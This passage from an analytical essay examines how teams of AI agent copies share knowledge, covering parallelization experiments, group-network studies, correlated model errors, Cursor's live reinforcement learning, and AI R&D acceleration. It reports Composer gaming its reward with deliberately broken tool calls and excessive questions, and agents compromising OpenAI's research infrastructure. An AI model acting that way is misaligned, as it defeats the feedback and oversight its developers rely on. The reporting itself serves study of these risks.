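|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
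| Predicting how mutations affect a virus protein's binding (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The team of 14 was never the best, and on the virus task each increase in size made the result worse. Most of these results come from single runs. On the drug task, repeat runs with nine agents ranged from 0.830 to 0.867, so the differences among the three larger teams could be chance. On the language-model task, the teams had between 38 and 71 training runs, and going from two agents to nine didn't improve the result. One would expect this from the AI Futures equations when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

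Using four chips in parallel instead of one cut the average time per experiment from 9.7 minutes to 4.4, including the agents' thinking time. The speedup was less than fourfold because the agents' thinking took as long as before. *AutoScientists* used Sonnet 4.6, and a faster model would reduce the delay from thinking.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every agent its own chip and fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight agents:

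$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973\,\log_{10}(2.631\,t + 1)\,\log_{10}(4.854\,N + 1)$$

Here $P$ is the average percentile, $N$ is the number of agents and $t$ is the time in hours. The formula puts one agent working for 72 hours at the 63rd percentile and eight agents working for nine hours at the 68th. Both use 72 hours of chip time, so there was no parallelization penalty over this range. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, eight researchers working for nine hours would achieve only as much as one working for about 25 hours. Several agents probably do better because they explore a wider range of solutions, while one agent gets stuck improving a mediocre one. The result fits Greenblatt's view that the penalty is mild for small groups and gets worse as they grow.

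The same formula predicts the 87th percentile for a thousand agents after 24 hours and the 92nd for a million. Those figures are unreliable because the experiment used at most eight agents and the modellers chose a formula that can't exceed 100. But they show how slowly the benefit grows if the logarithmic relationship holds.

Larger teams also worked faster in an experiment with robots. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent controls its own robot and can copy or merge training recipes other agents have found. Adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a working recipe. Here, too, the number of agents and the amount of equipment rose together.

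The largest test so far involved software engineering, not research. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch without internet access. On five very hard programs, the average share of tests that the rebuilt software passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. For one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The average gain for pandoc was about 2.4 percentage points per doubling up to 128 agents and 1.4 per doubling after that.

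The pandoc runs also give a rough estimate of the parallelization penalty. Eight agents took 90 minutes to pass 30% of the tests, and 128 agents took 30 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore three times as fast, which implies

$$\lambda = \frac{\log 3}{\log 16} \approx 0.4$$

This value is close to those forecasters have proposed for people, even though all the agents were copies that shared their findings and code as they worked. The times come from occasional checkpoints in a single set of runs, so the true value could be quite different. Still, the result provides no evidence that groups of more than a hundred copies avoid the penalty.

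### The population experiment

Trammell proposes giving one fixed research problem to larger and larger groups of agents, which would measure this directly. He warns that the experiment must separate the parallelization penalty from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score, as in the pandoc calculation, would separate the two, because every group would have to make the same amount of progress.

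Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. Zhan and colleagues used enough agents, but rebuilding a known program leaves little to discover and is much easier to divide up than a research problem. Gao and colleagues used almost exactly the problem that Trammell suggests, but with at most 14 agents. In the experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, labour and chips grew together, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. None of the three studies varied the coordination tools at each team size, so they can't show how fast Trammell's ceiling would rise as those tools improve.

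To measure shared learning as well, an experimenter would have to run every group size both with and without a common record, keeping the total number of chips the same throughout. If sharing only prevents duplicated work, it should help large groups keep up with small ones. If copies also learn to choose better experiments from each other's results, the groups that share should get more out of each experiment as the work goes on. A day with 1,000 agents would cost about half a million dollars at the weak-to-strong study's rate of $22 per agent-hour, which is a lot for a university but little for a company that trains frontier models.

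## Experiments on whether full sharing reduces discovery

Most experiments with AI agents compared teams that shared everything with agents that shared nothing. Researchers who study human groups have also tested the cases in between, and some found that a group discovers less when every member sees every result at once. Their usual explanation is that people copy the best solution they can see, so a group that sees everything is soon working on a single idea.

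### Ten searchers and two hills

Suppose ten searchers stand on a line of 100 positions. Each position is a possible solution, and its height is its value. A low hill peaks at position 20, with a value of 60. The value then falls to zero at position 50 and rises steadily to 100 at position 100. In each round, a searcher either takes one step uphill or jumps to the position of any searcher it can see that has a higher value. Nine searchers start on the low hill, at positions 11 to 19, and the tenth starts at position 55, where the value is 10.

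If they share results from the start, the tenth searcher sees a colleague at 57 and jumps to the low hill. All ten soon reach its peak and have no reason to leave.

Now suppose they work alone for 30 rounds before comparing results. Nine of them still end up on the low peak, but the tenth has climbed to 70. The others join it, and all ten reach 100. A delay of 20 rounds would have been too short, because the tenth searcher would have been at only 50 and would have switched to the lower hill.

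The delay has a drawback, because copying the best searcher at the start would have immediately raised the group's average value from 41.5 to 57. If the low hill had been the only one, waiting would have brought no benefit.

### Simulations of research groups

Lazer and Friedman studied this effect in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using simulated landscapes with many peaks. Each searcher copied its best neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise looked for a small improvement of its own. Networks that spread information quickly led to worse solutions in the long run.

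Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, got the same result with 16 searchers, averaged over a thousand runs. Searchers in a line, who saw only their immediate neighbours, did better than searchers who all saw one another. On landscapes with many peaks, the best solution found by fully connected groups that copied was worse than the best found by groups whose members had no contact. Copying raised the average member's result, but a company looking for a better training method mainly needs one good solution, which every AI copy can then adopt.

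Sharing evidence can do harm even when researchers don't copy each other. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four hypothetical medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is actually better. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. Both get slightly discouraging results. If all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, and nobody tests the new treatment again. If she had heard only her own result, her estimate would still be about 56% and she would run another trial.

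Zollman then simulated larger groups 10,000 times per network. Researchers in a ring, who each saw two neighbours' results, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. He also tried every possible network of six people. Depending on the network, groups succeeded roughly 80% to 90% of the time and took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average. The most reliable networks had few connections, and the fastest had nearly every possible connection.

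This benefit of sharing less depends on the problem being very hard. In Zollman's simulation, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulation with other values. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups also had less to gain. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time after an average of 20 rounds. The ring was always right, but it took 1,977 rounds.

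Few companies would wait a hundred times as long to avoid an error rate below 1%, so full sharing would seem acceptable for a workforce of a million copies if they resembled the simulated researchers. But those researchers started with different opinions, drawn at random, while copies of one model may start with nearly the same opinion. If every copy gives the new treatment a 49% chance of being better, none of them will test it, and restricting communication won't help, because it can only preserve differences of opinion that already exist.

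Deliberate exploration can remove the need to limit sharing. Rosenstock and colleagues also reran a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight agents sometimes try the option that looks worse. Agents that tried it 5% of the time earned more in a ring, where each agent shares only with its two neighbours, than when they shared everything with everyone. Agents that tried it 35% of the time earned more with full sharing. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

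### Experiments with people

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked groups of six to design a remedy for a virtual virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time, and certain combinations unlocked a new, more valuable ingredient. The game had two lines of discovery, A and B, and players needed ingredients from both to get past the third step. Each player had 72 trials.

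In fully connected groups, players saw all five colleagues' remedies after every trial. In partly connected groups, players worked in three pairs, and from trial 36 a player occasionally visited another pair. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but on average they reached their best solution after only 35 trials. No fully connected group reached the third step on both lines, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven then combined the two lines.

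In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had followed the same line despite their isolation, so visits gave them nothing to combine. In the other two, the pairs had started on different lines, but the less successful players saw a better solution during a visit, and the whole group converged on it.

Copies of one model would probably fail in the first way more often. If each pair picked a line at random, all three pairs would pick the same one a quarter of the time, which is how often it happened here. If the pairs were copies that each had a 90% chance of picking line A, all three would pick the same line 73% of the time.

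*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) used a task closer to AI research. The researchers recruited 180 data scientists for eight pairs of competitions, in which participants chose the variables for a statistical model. One problem had 14 variables and therefore 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant either changed one variable or adopted someone else's whole model. Participants in sparse networks saw the work of four fixed neighbours, while those in full networks saw the four best models in the group.

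After the first round, the average model in the full networks was 69% better than in the sparse networks. By the end, the sparse networks had won all eight contests, and their best models were on average 20% better. Four sparse networks found the best possible model, and no full network did. Participants explored equally often in both kinds of network, but those in the sparse networks started from more varied models. Whenever a change lowered someone's score, the program restored the old model, so participants could not accept a temporary loss to reach something better. Brackbill and Centola tested whether this restriction mattered by running simulations in which searchers sometimes moved to worse solutions, and the effect of the network stayed much the same.

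Mason and Watts found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), a series of 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Their landscape also had several peaks, yet groups did better when information spread quickly. Derex and Boyd attributed the difference to the task. Mason and Watts's players searched a map for the best spot and could try any point at any time, so one lucky guess could get a group off a low peak. In the remedy game, players could reach a later discovery only through earlier ones.

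AI research includes both kinds of problem. Choosing the learning rate for a training run is like searching the map, since a researcher can try any value directly. Developing a training method that works only after several other changes is more like the remedy game, since a group that drops the method early may never learn how well it works.

Another explanation, from Akçakır and colleagues, is that people in a network can help each other think as well as copy each other. In their simulation, each searcher has one of 100 skills, which lets it see some moves that others miss. A searcher that collaborates asks its neighbours what they would try from its position. When searchers collaborated but never copied, fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line. Groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

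This is encouraging for copies that can discuss each other's work, but the benefit in the simulation comes from differences in skill, and copies with the same skill would see the same moves. Real copies would differ at least in what they had read and done that day. That might be enough for one copy to notice a bug in another's work, but not to suggest a different research programme.

### Learning agents with shared memories

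Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues tested the idea on groups of ten small neural networks in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022). Each network learned by trial and error to play a game of combining elements, such as earth and water, to make new ones. It could send samples of its recorded experience to its neighbours, which trained on them along with their own. One version of the game closely followed the remedy experiment, with two paths that each offered rewards but had to be combined for the highest reward.

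| How the ten agents shared | Trials in which any agent found the best solution |
|---|---|
| In pairs, with occasional visits | 65% |
| With nearby agents and a few distant ones | 30% |
| In a ring | 20% |
| All experience sent to one central learner | 5% |
| Everyone's experience shared with everyone | 0% |
| Weight corrections sent to one central model | 0% |

The last method is the closest to Hinton's averaging of weight changes. On an easier version of the game, with a single path, it was the fastest, finding the solution in about 36,000 steps, compared with 311,000 when all ten agents shared experience and 648,000 for one agent alone. Some of this speed came from a more efficient learning algorithm, but the comparison suggests that the same tight pooling can be best on one problem and fail completely on another.

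Measurements of the agents' memories help explain the failures. With full sharing, each agent's memory was more varied than in any other arrangement, but the group's combined memory was less varied. So copies that share everything could each be better informed while the company as a whole explores less.

Larger groups did worse with full sharing and better with partial sharing, the reverse of what Rosenstock and colleagues found about group size. The difference between the tasks probably explains this too. Extra researchers comparing two treatments supply more evidence about both, but extra agents in the element game can fill everyone's memory with the path most of them already prefer.

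These agents started with no knowledge and couldn't reason about whether to keep exploring. Language-model agents can reason about this, and the evidence on them is more favourable to sharing. In the digit-recognition task that Park and colleagues describe, the sharing team quickly settled on one agent's design and still beat agents working separately. But no team shared after a delay, so the experiment can't show whether waiting would have led to an even smaller program.

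### How alike language models are

How much sharing narrows a group's search depends partly on how similar its members were to begin with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 language models by having each write 50 answers to the same open-ended requests. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if every model had a style entirely its own, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

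Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize the study's broader conclusion that models form a hivemind. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, they argue that the study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, so much of the similarity it found comes from comparing answers to the same request. Some additional similarity remained after they corrected for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

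Errors are easier to compare than styles, because a question usually has one right answer and several wrong ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined up to 349 models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers, so better models won't necessarily make more varied mistakes.

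In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model had given the right answer. A research team can do better than a vote by running an experiment, but only if it tests the unpopular answer.

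A standard formula shows how much shared errors can reduce the value of a large group. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $N$ copies' estimates is only as accurate as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent judges, and adding nine million more copies makes almost no difference. Adding a second model whose errors had nothing in common with those of the first would double the number to 20. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since the studies of language models measured how often they agree, which is a different quantity.

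Similar models may also be worse at catching each other's mistakes. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it already considers that answer plausible. Suppose a copy reads notes from another copy and from an unrelated source, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If it accepts 60% of the other copy's errors but only 20% of the unrelated source's, it will pick up three times as many errors from the other copy.

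### Ways to keep copies exploring

The simplest remedy is to give copies different instructions. This helped the nine Claude agents in Anthropic's experiment, whose ideas otherwise soon converged on a few types. In the example with two hills, the operator could tell the tenth searcher to read everyone's results but stay on its own hill until it stops rising. The other nine could then share from the start, and after 26 rounds the tenth would pass them with a value of 62. This is better than the 30-round delay because nobody has to wait for information. The drawback is that one searcher gets low results for 26 rounds, and on most landscapes the unpopular hill will be the lower one.

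An AI company should find it easier than a scientific community does to keep some researchers working on unlikely ideas. Zollman (2025) describes exploration as a public good in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field. A researcher who pursues an unlikely idea loses time if it fails, while everyone benefits if it works, so researchers left to themselves may explore too little. AI copies don't need publications or promotions, and their operator can assign a tenth of them to ideas that the rest consider unpromising.

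Training copies on different data or fine-tuning them differently might give them different ideas, not just different assignments. Trammell expects this to make AI teams more diverse than human ones eventually, because developers can reshape a neural network far more than anyone can reshape a brain, though he agrees that today's copies are much less diverse than people. Models from different developers make similar errors, which is a reason to doubt that small differences in training would be enough. But those developers mostly compete on the same tests and weren't trying to make their models think differently, so this is weak evidence about what a deliberate attempt could achieve.

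Making copies different also makes it harder to pool what they learn, since weight merging works best on models whose weights have stayed similar. A company could get around this by sharing written results among several distinct models and updating each model's weights separately, though each model would then learn directly from fewer copies.

Operators could also delay sharing or limit who sees what. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (*Divide and conquer*, 2018) found that populations accumulate the most innovations when they are split up to an intermediate degree. Very small, isolated groups lose knowledge and discover less. The right delay depends on how long it takes to see whether a new idea is valuable. If that requires a two-week training run, the delay would still need to be two weeks, even for copies that think 30 times as fast as people.

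Delaying the release of results slows research considerably if copies learn to choose experiments from one another's results. In the earlier illustration, full pooling among ten groups doubled the value of each experiment, so groups that shared nothing would have to find ideas twice as valuable to do as well. An operator could avoid most of this loss by releasing results immediately and withholding only the ranking of the approaches, though the copies might work out the ranking themselves.

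### When instant sharing helps and when it hurts

Instant sharing is safest for lessons that are easy to check and don't influence which direction a copy takes. If one copy finds that a server can't receive weights, every other copy should know at once. Instant sharing also suits failed experiments that clearly rule something out and problems with one obvious path to the solution.

The risk that full sharing reduces discovery is greatest when early results are poor guides to an idea's eventual value and the copies all switch to whichever idea is ahead. Early results are often poor guides when choosing a research direction. A method that does worse in small models may do better in large ones, and a new approach often starts out behind one that researchers have been refining for years.

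Sharing through weights carries more of this risk than sharing through text. A copy can read that another approach is ahead and still continue with its own, especially if instructed to. A weight update gives every copy the same new habits and preferences, including any mistaken view of which experiments are worth running. A company that wanted both speed and variety could therefore train general skills into the shared weights and give research directions through instructions and notes.

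In a takeoff model, the gain from shared learning should therefore depend on both how the company manages its copies and how fast they can communicate. The size of sharing's effect on discovery is unknown for language-model agents. An experimenter could measure it by giving equally capable teams the same chips and varying only the timing of sharing, on a problem whose best solution at first looks worse than the alternatives.

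## Deployed systems that learn from many copies at once

Most AI models in everyday use don't learn from each other's work until the developer releases a new version. The best-documented exception is Composer, the AI agent in Cursor's code editor. Cursor trains Composer on how users respond to its work and can ship an improved version about every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains the process.

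### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer gets most of its ability from training in simulated coding environments. A simulation can reproduce a computer fairly accurately, but not the person who instructs Composer and judges the result. Cursor therefore trains Composer further on real use.

Each cycle starts with a version of Composer that is already serving users. Software in the editor records how people respond to its work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs automatic tests on the new version and releases it to users if it hasn't become significantly worse at anything. Users' interactions with many separate copies in the morning can therefore change how Composer behaves for other users the same evening.

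Cursor updates so often because this kind of training works best on attempts that the current version made itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain why, using an earlier and simpler model. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to offer a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. The reward could be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for offering nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

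$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The training program then changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R$ is the reward for suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to that suggestion. Each accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards making it more likely, and each rejected one pushes them the other way.

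The average has to cover suggestions from the model being trained. After an update, all the recorded suggestions come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can take the next step. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million per step.

### How much one interaction teaches

Cursor measured the effect of learning from users on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These tests are better evidence than most company figures because they compare versions of the same model over the same period. But they don't show that learning from users was the best use of the chips, since extra practice in simulations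 might have helped as much.

The gains are small for the amount of experience behind them. Each cycle uses "billions" of tokens, and even two billion is about 7.5 years of nonstop thinking at human speed, or 100,000 interactions if a typical one used 20,000 tokens. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles the gains took, but even if they took only one, a programmer who got feedback on seven years of work would probably improve by more than 2%. However, Composer was already skilled when the live training began, so it had fewer easy lessons left to learn.

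A gain this small is also hard to confirm. Suppose users kept 80% of edits before the training and 81.8% after it. Cursor would need about 7,300 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the gain came from twenty equal updates, confirming any one update would take about 2.9 million edits from each version. This fits Jackson and colleagues' remark that the feedback is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

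Some of the improvement could come from caution. If an agent attempts fewer difficult edits, a larger share of its edits will survive, even if it hasn't become a better programmer. Tab improved in roughly this way, mostly by learning when not to make a suggestion. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, so they would get almost the same number of useful suggestions and 28% fewer useless ones.

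More detailed feedback might teach more per interaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with a model of 1.5 billion weights and 3,000 coding problems. A much larger model took the place of users and graded each attempt from 0 to 10. Such a grade carries up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for "accepted" or "rejected". The small model's average score on new problems rose from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than the 6.5 of a related model with 32 billion weights. However, the same grader marked the final test, so the small model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly.

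### When every copy learns the same mistake

Live training also taught Composer to game its reward in at least two ways. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

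Composer's other trick was to ask the user a question instead of writing code. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so asking let it avoid the risk of a penalty. This was harder to spot because asking is sensible when a request is unclear. Nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many questions, and Composer began to make fewer and fewer edits. Cursor caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

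Averaging across copies doesn't protect against faults like these, because many copies learn the same bad habit from a flaw in the reward. The update then passes the habit to every copy, including those whose own work never exposed the flaw. In a human company, a bad habit has to spread from person to person, and some people never pick it up.

The correction spreads just as widely, and a developer can go back to the old weights. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. A user whose code doesn't work will complain, which in effect gives Cursor a bug report. But this works only for failures that users notice quickly. If Composer wrote code that ran correctly but had a hidden security flaw, users would keep the edit, and the training would reward it. Poor research advice is similar,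 because a laboratory might follow it for months before anyone realised it was poor.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing every version before release, but the tests add to the delay. The time a lesson takes to reach other copies is at least

$$t = t_{\text{feedback}} + t_{\text{training}} + t_{\text{testing}} + t_{\text{release}}$$

Faster chips can shorten the training and some of the testing. They do less to speed up feedback, which depends on people and on how long the work takes. Composer usually gets a response within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this to change as agents work in the background for hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished job. Feedback on a research decision may have to wait for a whole training run, however fast the rest of the cycle is.

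### Why general models still learn through releases

Even Cursor's system works in batches, since no copy's weights change during a conversation. The leading general models appear to update much less often. In their account of Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that most other developers train on fixed datasets or use paid raters, and release a new model only every few months. Named releases were still the norm in November 2026, when Anthropic announced the successors to version 5.1 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Cursor also makes named releases, such as Composer 2.5 (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*).

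A developer can train the next release on records of how people used the last one, but the lessons from that use may take months to reach the weights. Until then, copies can share them only as text.

One obstacle to faster updates is the quality of the feedback. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and the code either runs or fails. But someone who asks a general model for medical or legal advice may thank it for a wrong answer, and a developer who trained on that reaction would teach every copy to give pleasing answers. General models also have many more skills to forget than a model that only writes code. RLinf kept its updates small to avoid forgetting, even though its model was small.

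Privacy is another obstacle. A company may be willing to let a model read its unreleased product plans, but not to let that model learn them and then answer its competitors' questions. Removing what a model has learned from a document is much harder than deleting the document from a database. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could keep some lessons inside the company that supplied them.

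Safety checks are slower still. Anthropic tests its major models for dangerous abilities before release, and outside reviews take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the risks from models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had released a new version every five hours, it would have released about 540 between those dates. Reviewers would have had to test a sample of versions or assess the updating process.

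Several of these obstacles are smaller inside an AI company. The copies all work for one organisation, so privacy matters less, and experiments give clearer feedback than conversations with the public. A company could therefore let its internal research agents learn from each other long before it updated a public model in the same way. But internal use also has risks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company temporarily shut down part of its training system in July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A laboratory whose copies shared lessons through constant weight updates would have to stop that sharing during such a pause.

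### A thousand agents and one proof

In AI companies' largest published experiments with teams of agents, the agents share information through written records, not weight updates. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours.

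| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Shared record | Prove2Me, a platform for proofs | General database and code repository |
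| Help from people | Occasional direction from a researcher | List of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch and 47 proved lemmas |

Prove2Me links each statement to the smaller statements an agent has split it into, so agents can find pieces that are ready to work on. It also describes each statement in ordinary language. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, explains that contributors can search these descriptions and reuse a result instead of proving it again. The finished proof needed 29,500 intermediate theorems, so agents could have wasted a lot of effort proving the same results twice. Anthropic's early attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

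For the November run, Anthropic gave the agents a plain database, which they used to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent submitted proofs to a common repository, where a program checked them. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. This structure probably made coordination easier. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

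The larger November team was about nine times as fast as the September team because it produced about three times as much text per hour and needed only about a third as much text to finish. The September agents together wrote about 23 million tokens an hour, and the November agents about 70 million.

Adding agents can explain the higher output per hour, although a team perhaps twenty times as large produced only three times as much. Helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to check their work. The reduction in text is harder to explain. A better model would need fewer attempts, and the 47 lemmas gave the team a head start. Better sharing could also have reduced duplication, but its effect can't be isolated because Anthropic changed the model, team size, tools and starting material at once.

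The earlier failures without Prove2Me are stronger evidence that a shared record matters, at least for keeping a large project organised. They show less about whether agents become more skilled by learning from each other, because an agent can use another's lemma without getting better at proving theorems. Proofs are also unusually safe to share because a computer rejects any that are wrong, while wrong results from AI experiments may go undetected.

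Trammell's limit on parallel work may be rising, however. In September, dozens of agents seemed to need a specialised platform, but by November a thousand agents could manage with general tools. If newer models can organise themselves with less help, more copies will be able to work together usefully as models improve.

### Faster research at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reported that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Its researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown significantly, so agents may not have been the main reason for the increase in experiments.

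OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures measure how often agents finish assigned tasks, not how much faster research goes. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures improve, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

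The most suggestive observation is that OpenAI's researchers now post less in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held regular sessions to help with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Agents can evidently supply some of the knowledge that people used to get from colleagues, which saves the kind of communication effort that copying was supposed to remove.

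The agents may not be learning from each other, since a capable agent can diagnose a fault by reading the code and error messages, even if no copy has seen it before. Sharing could even decline. When a colleague answers a question in a company channel, everyone there can read the answer, but when an agent fixes the problem in a private session, others can't learn from it unless the agent writes it down. OpenAI could test whether agents learn from each other by counting how often they consult notes from other sessions and checking whether they succeed more often when they do.

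More use of agents also means more spending on the chips that run them. In August, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of use ran more than $7,000 of agent time a day, at customer prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users ran as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI's models also improved over those months. Either the higher spending or the better models could raise success rates without any increase in sharing.

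METR tried to measure the speed of research more directly at Anthropic, where it spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes evidence from an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

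Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which is about the chips available for experiments. METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration covers everything AI contributes, whether the agents share lessons or work alone. Outsiders have little chance of separating these contributions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid helping competitors.

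The timing of the acceleration doesn't settle the question either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that scores from public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos. Scores from unreleased models make the acceleration look steadier. A single jump would suggest that a better model was responsible. Steady acceleration would be expected if lessons were accumulating, but also if internal models kept improving.

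Researchers have also tried to infer how much more each person at Anthropic gets done. In July, Kwa (2026) started from the company's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as they had before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, their output would have risen by

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and some of the extra code may be of little use, so Kwa preferred an estimate of about 2.5.

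Cotra got a much higher figure in November by working backwards from METR's result. Developers also make progress by training on more chips, so doubling the overall pace would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If research labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

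Neither calculation has a term for shared learning, so any benefit from it is part of the estimated gain in labour. Counting agents doesn't isolate it. With a parallelization penalty of 0.5, OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays for each human one would be equivalent to making the human staff only about twice as fast:

$$(1 + 3.1)^{0.5} \approx 2.0$$

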